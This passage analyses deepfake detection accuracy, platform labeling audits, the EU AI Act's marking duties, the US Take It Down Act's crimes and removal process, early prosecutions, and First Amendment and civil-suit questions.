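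*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had circulated in 2024. On a standard accuracy measure, leading open-source detectors scored 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have both changed since then, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the difficulty remains because developers can't train a detector on the output of generators that don't exist yet.

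Even a fairly accurate detector can flag more real images than fakes when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images are fake, a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real images will flag 90 fakes and 495 real images. Only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged images are fake. A platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove more than five real images for every fake.

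The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker who looks only at suspicious material. If half of the 10,000 images were fake, it would flag 4,750, and 4,500 of those would be fake. Detectors are therefore better for deciding what a person should examine next than for judging everything people upload.

### What platforms label

In March 2026 a journalist at Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. The results appear in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*:

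| Platform | Share of AI-made posts labeled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform but Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, which covered 516 posts. But these were easy cases, since the files came from large companies that had promised to mark them and nobody had tried to hide anything.

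Many of the failures were mundane, and engineers could fix them without any scientific advance. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee and got full marks from Wang and colleagues, yet it marked its AI images with an older, unsigned kind of tag. LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not that tag, while Instagram apparently read the tag but not Content Credentials, according to IPTC (2026). Pinterest read both but missed Google's credentials, which used a different version of the C2PA standard from OpenAI's. The companies' own checking tools may be harder to fix. In August, Indicator reported that it found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

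Combining methods helps less than one might hope. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a checking tool could get from a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 justified high confidence, though this is a count of possible outcomes, not a share of real files. In all 20, either the file still carries a valid record or its watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file. A copy that a platform has resized meets neither condition. Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to investigators. That would prevent many mistakes, but for now most pictures online would get no result.

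### The EU's marking and labelling duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes the voluntary promise a legal requirement. Providers of generative systems must mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical work. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, but providers whose systems were on the market before that date had until December 2 to start marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

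The main criticism is that people who want to deceive won't mark their fakes. A fraudster can choose a tool that adds no mark, such as an open-weight model with the marking code deleted, and the disclosure duty doesn't apply to a private person who makes a fake at home. Kazempourradi and colleagues also point out that the law sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate, so providers and regulators may disagree for years about what counts as robust.

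Article 50 also doesn't require platforms to preserve the marks or show them to users, the steps where Indicator found that labeling fails. From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it. Young and colleagues worry that such a rule could lead platforms to display older, unsigned data that anyone can edit. Labels offer little to victims of fake nudes, but the EU's duties should still make ordinary AI content easier to identify, because most people use mainstream tools and don't tamper with the results.

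### What labels do to viewers

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed misleading AI-made images to 7,579 Americans. Every label they tried made people less likely to believe the accompanying claim. Labels that only marked the image as AI-made had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post.

Video may be harder to discount. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still treated the person as guilty despite a warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. Viewers could therefore believe a label on a political deepfake and still be influenced by the video.

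Labels may also make unlabeled fakes more credible. The best-known evidence is *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), in which Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines and found that people then rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they otherwise would have. The effect may differ in size for AI labels, which describe how something was made rather than whether it is true. But AI labeling also marks some fakes and misses others. On Instagram, 90 of Indicator's 105 synthetic images went up with no label.

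Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing label no longer looked like approval. This supports signing authentic pictures as well as marking fakes, though hardly any news pictures carry a credential yet.

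## Laws on publishing and removing deepfakes

Labeling a picture as fake doesn't remove it or punish the person who posted it. Supporters of criminal penalties and removal duties want the law to do both. Posting a fake nude wrongs the person in it, whichever tool made the picture, and a law against posting it doesn't restrict lawful uses of the same models.

Such a law also works where no single company's safeguard would. James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty in April 2026 and became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. If one had refused him, he could have tried another.

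The sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act wanted it to apply to platforms as well as offenders. Senator Ted Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction* that large technology companies could "no longer turn a blind eye". NCMEC expects the removal requirement to give children in other countries some protection.

### What the Take It Down Act makes a crime

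The U.S. Congress wrote parallel offenses for real intimate images and digital forgeries, and both took effect on May 19, 2025. To convict someone over a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and that:

- the person depicted did not consent to its publication;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
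- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The second condition may cause trouble for adult performers, because a defendant could argue that the victim had already shown her body commercially.

If the forgery depicts a minor, prosecutors need not prove any of those four points. They must instead show that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. This offense excludes child pornography, which other federal laws cover.

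| Maximum prison term | Adult depicted | Minor depicted |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish one | 18 months | 30 months |

Courts must also order offenders to pay restitution and forfeit any proceeds. One exception protects a person who publishes a forgery "of himself or herself". The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against image-based abuse, warned that an abuser might exploit this exception by appearing in the picture with the victim. A court could read the exception more narrowly, but Congress could have ruled out the abuser's reading by adding a few words.

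### One request, from report to removal

The removal duty took effect a year after the criminal provisions. It applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and to any site that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate imagery as part of its business. It doesn't apply to email, broadband providers, or sites that mostly choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comment section.

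A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network can ask the platform to remove it. Her request must include her physical or electronic signature, enough information to locate the picture, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, and her contact details. She doesn't need a lawyer or a police report. The FTC advises platforms to accept requests from people without an account and to give each request a tracking number.

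The platform then has until nine on Wednesday to remove the picture and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies", so she does not have to report every exact duplicate. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists this duty to find copies among the parts of the Act that remain uncertain. The FTC's guide for businesses is stricter than the statute on this point, because it says platforms "must find and remove these copies" within 48 hours.

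If someone crops a removed picture and posts it again, the Take It Down Act doesn't require the platform to look for it, because a cropped picture is not an identical copy on any ordinary reading. The victim must find it and send a new request, which gives the platform another 48 hours to remove it. Digital fingerprints could catch many such copies. The FTC suggests that platforms use them to block re-uploads and share them through NCMEC's Take It Down service for minors and StopNCII for adults, but the Act doesn't require this.

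If the platform ignores her, she can complain to the FTC, which can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The FTC can't delete the picture, and the Act doesn't give her a right to sue the platform.

### Prosecutions and seizures

Strahler's case began with a woman who had ended a relationship with him. Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that she received threats and AI-made images of herself having sex with male relatives, while Strahler posed as a sympathetic friend. Local police arrested him in January 2025, and he admitted sending the messages, but by April he was harassing her again. Investigators eventually linked him to at least six women.

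*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that Strahler was sentenced to 15 years on September 8, 2026. At most two of those years can come from the Act, because he pleaded guilty to only one count of publishing digital forgeries. The rest are for cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which were already crimes before the Act. An offender who only posts fakes of adults would therefore face a much shorter sentence.

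Prosecutors in New York charged two more men in May 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that one posted at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and that the other posted about 113 albums depicting about 50 women, some of whom were not public figures. Each faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

Authorities have also targeted whole sites. In June 2026 federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women. This was the first domain seizure under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had drawn attention to the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice. In September, New York prosecutors seized 12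 more sites with sexual fakes of 1,200 people, Cole (2026) reports in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*. Operators can open new domains, so the arrest in France may matter more than the seizure.

Beck counted three defendants in the Act's first 14 months, all accused of large-scale posting or persistent harassment. He doubts the law will do as much about an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that these cases are getting harder to prosecute. Three defendants are too few to show whether the Act deters anyone. Strahler's behavior after his first arrest is a reason for caution, though at the time he faced only local misdemeanor charges.

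### Whether platforms take the pictures down

In 2024, before the Act, researchers including a team at the University of Michigan ran the best experiment on removal. They posted 50 AI-made nude images on X and reported half under X's policy on nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, University of Michigan, 2026) presents the result as evidence that legal pressure matters.

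That is the most likely explanation, because American copyright law exposes a platform to damages if it ignores a valid notice, and in 2024 no federal law did the same for intimate images. But copyright is a poor remedy for most victims, since the rights to a photo usually belong to whoever took it. The study covered one platform and a small number of images, and it can't show how X behaves now that both kinds of report have legal force. Repeating the study would be the most direct test of the Act, but nobody appears to have published a repeat.

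Evidence from 2026 mostly concerns whether platforms have a reporting process. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reviewers checked 16 apps and platforms three times between May 12 and May 19. They found a way to report deepfake nudes on all of them except Apple's, but did not test whether reports led to removal.

The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. It also sent warnings to a dozen nudifier companies. In its template for those warnings, the FTC tells the company that staff have reason to believe it is a covered platform and is not complying. The removal duty is poorly suited to nudifiers that show their results only to the customer, because victims can't ask for the removal of pictures they don't know exist.

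In September the FTC was still encouraging complaints, in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December it appeared to have neither sued a platform under the Act nor published a count of complaints. The apparent lack of suits could mean that platforms are complying, but it could equally mean that the agency lacks capacity. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told Congress that enforcement would require specialized software, staff and expertise, according to CyberScoop's *FTC wants a new, segregated software system to police deepfake porn* (2025).

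Removing this material from large platforms also misses many of the sites that specialize in it. In late September 2026, Shultz and colleagues, writing for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, used Google's search tools to look for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites known for deepfake pornography, celebrity leaks or voyeuristic photos. They found manipulated sexual images online of eight members, all women, or about 3 percent of the women in the Parliament.

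Their headline figure, one in six women members, comes from a much wider count of 50 members, 46 of them women. That count includes 22 members whose names appear on pages that put a link to a nudifier beside a biography or portrait, and 37 for whom Google listed a page but the researchers found no content, which may have disappeared or never existed. Some members fall into more than one group. The eight are the better measure of how many members had deepfakes online, although a search limited to indexed pages on 200 sites would miss private chats and most social media. The count of 50 measures how widely these sites use politicians' names to attract visitors.

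The search also found traces of sites that no longer existed. Google still returned results from CFAKE for ten members more than three months after the seizure. Anyone who searches for a politician's name can learn from these results that such pictures existed, even though the results don't restore the pictures.

None of this evidence shows whether a 48-hour removal deadline works, because EU law doesn't set one. Shultz and colleagues note that Britain, like the United States, now requires removal within 48 hours. They doubt that such rules can do enough alone, since the victim has to find the picture first and many of the sites hosting these pictures are small and offshore.

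### False requests and wrongful removal

A moderator who receives a removal request sees a nude picture and a signature, and often can't tell whether the signer is the person depicted or whether that person agreed to publication. Leaving up an unlawful picture could cost the platform $53,088, while the Take It Down Act shields it from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. Unlike copyright law, the Act provides no way for the person who posted something to contest its removal, or for victims of knowingly false notices to sue. The law professor Jess Miers therefore calls it "a weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has made similar warnings.

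The removal duty is also broader than the crime. Prosecutors must show that a picture is not a matter of public concern, but a person requesting its removal does not have to. A politician could in principle request the removal of a newsworthy image.

Supporters can answer that speed matters more here than in a copyright dispute. If the poster could restore a picture by contesting its removal, more people would see it during the dispute, and the victim might have to deal with her abuser. Unlike a mistaken removal, her humiliation can't be reversed. The text also requires only that platforms "reasonably comply", and its liability shield applies only where the unlawful publication is apparent from the facts.

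These answers justify removing pictures first, but they don't justify leaving posters with no remedy afterward. Congress could penalize knowingly false requests and let posters appeal while the picture stays down, with little harm to real victims. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to include removal requests in their transparency reports. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether wrongful removals are rare or common.

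### Encrypted messages and selective enforcement

The Act exempts email but not encrypted messaging, and its definition of a covered platform includes services that host users' messages. Operators of end-to-end encrypted services can't read users' messages, so they can't search them for copies. Two civil-liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, fear that companies will protect themselves by weakening encryption or scanning messages on users' phones.

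A company could argue that it has no "known" copies if it can't see any, and that a private message isn't published. Both arguments look reasonable, but the FTC or a court might not accept them. An explicit exemption would have been safer for companies, but it would have left victims unable to require removal from private group chats, where fakes of classmates can easily spread.

The FTC's role also raises a political worry. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. That month, he removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners. In *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, a report for The Verge, Feiner warns that the law could help government censors more than victims. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative also raised the opposite danger, that platforms close to the administration might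 feel free to ignore reports.

The 15 companies the FTC wrote to included X, whose owner, Elon Musk, had worked in the administration. But sending a letter takes little effort, and whom the agency sues will be a better test of its impartiality. If it published the complaints about each platform, outsiders could compare its cases with the platforms' records.

### How far the First Amendment allows such laws

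The criminal offense is probably easier to defend in court than the removal duty. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld state laws against publishing real intimate images, largely because the laws were narrow and protected privacy. The federal offense has similar limits. But a forgery reveals no private fact, so prosecutors may have to rely more on the harm it does to the real person it depicts.

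Cole reports that a federal appeals panel ruled in August 2026 that the Constitution protects possessing AI-made child sexual abuse material at home, provided that it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material. The Take It Down Act requires an identifiable person and punishes publication, so it is further from the conduct that the panel protected.

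Laws against political deepfakes have fared worse. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down two California laws on deceptive election content. One required large platforms to block or label such content, and Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230. The other restricted publication, and he held that it violated the First Amendment. One of the challengers, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Courts strongly protect political speech even when it is false, and officials who decide which election videos are deceptive may have a stake in the result. Both problems are smaller when the deepfake is a fake nude of a private citizen.

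Congress is still considering broader removal rules. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee passed a bill to let people report AI deepfakes for removal, although some senators wanted First Amendment concerns settled before a full vote.

### Civil suits and cloned voices

Since 2022 federal law has let people sue over the disclosure of their real intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of sexual deepfakes a similar right, with damages of $150,000, or more if the deepfake is connected to stalking or assault. The Senate passed it without objection in January 2026. The Senate had also passed an earlier version in 2024, but the House did not pass it. A right to sue would help victims whose cases prosecutors decline, if they can identify an offender who is able to pay damages.

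The United States has mostly applied older laws to cloned voices. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-made voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025. The commission's ruling avoids much of the legal trouble that defeated California's election laws, because it regulates how a call is made, not whether its message is true.

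Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses. In November 2026, a Florida man received 47 months in federal prison for a scheme in which he used AI to mimic a popular streamer's voice and took about $260,000 in cryptocurrency from investors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). His sentence is nearly twice the maximum for publishing a forged nude of an adult. Investigators could arrest him because he lived in Florida, but a caller overseas who uses a false number is much harder to arrest.
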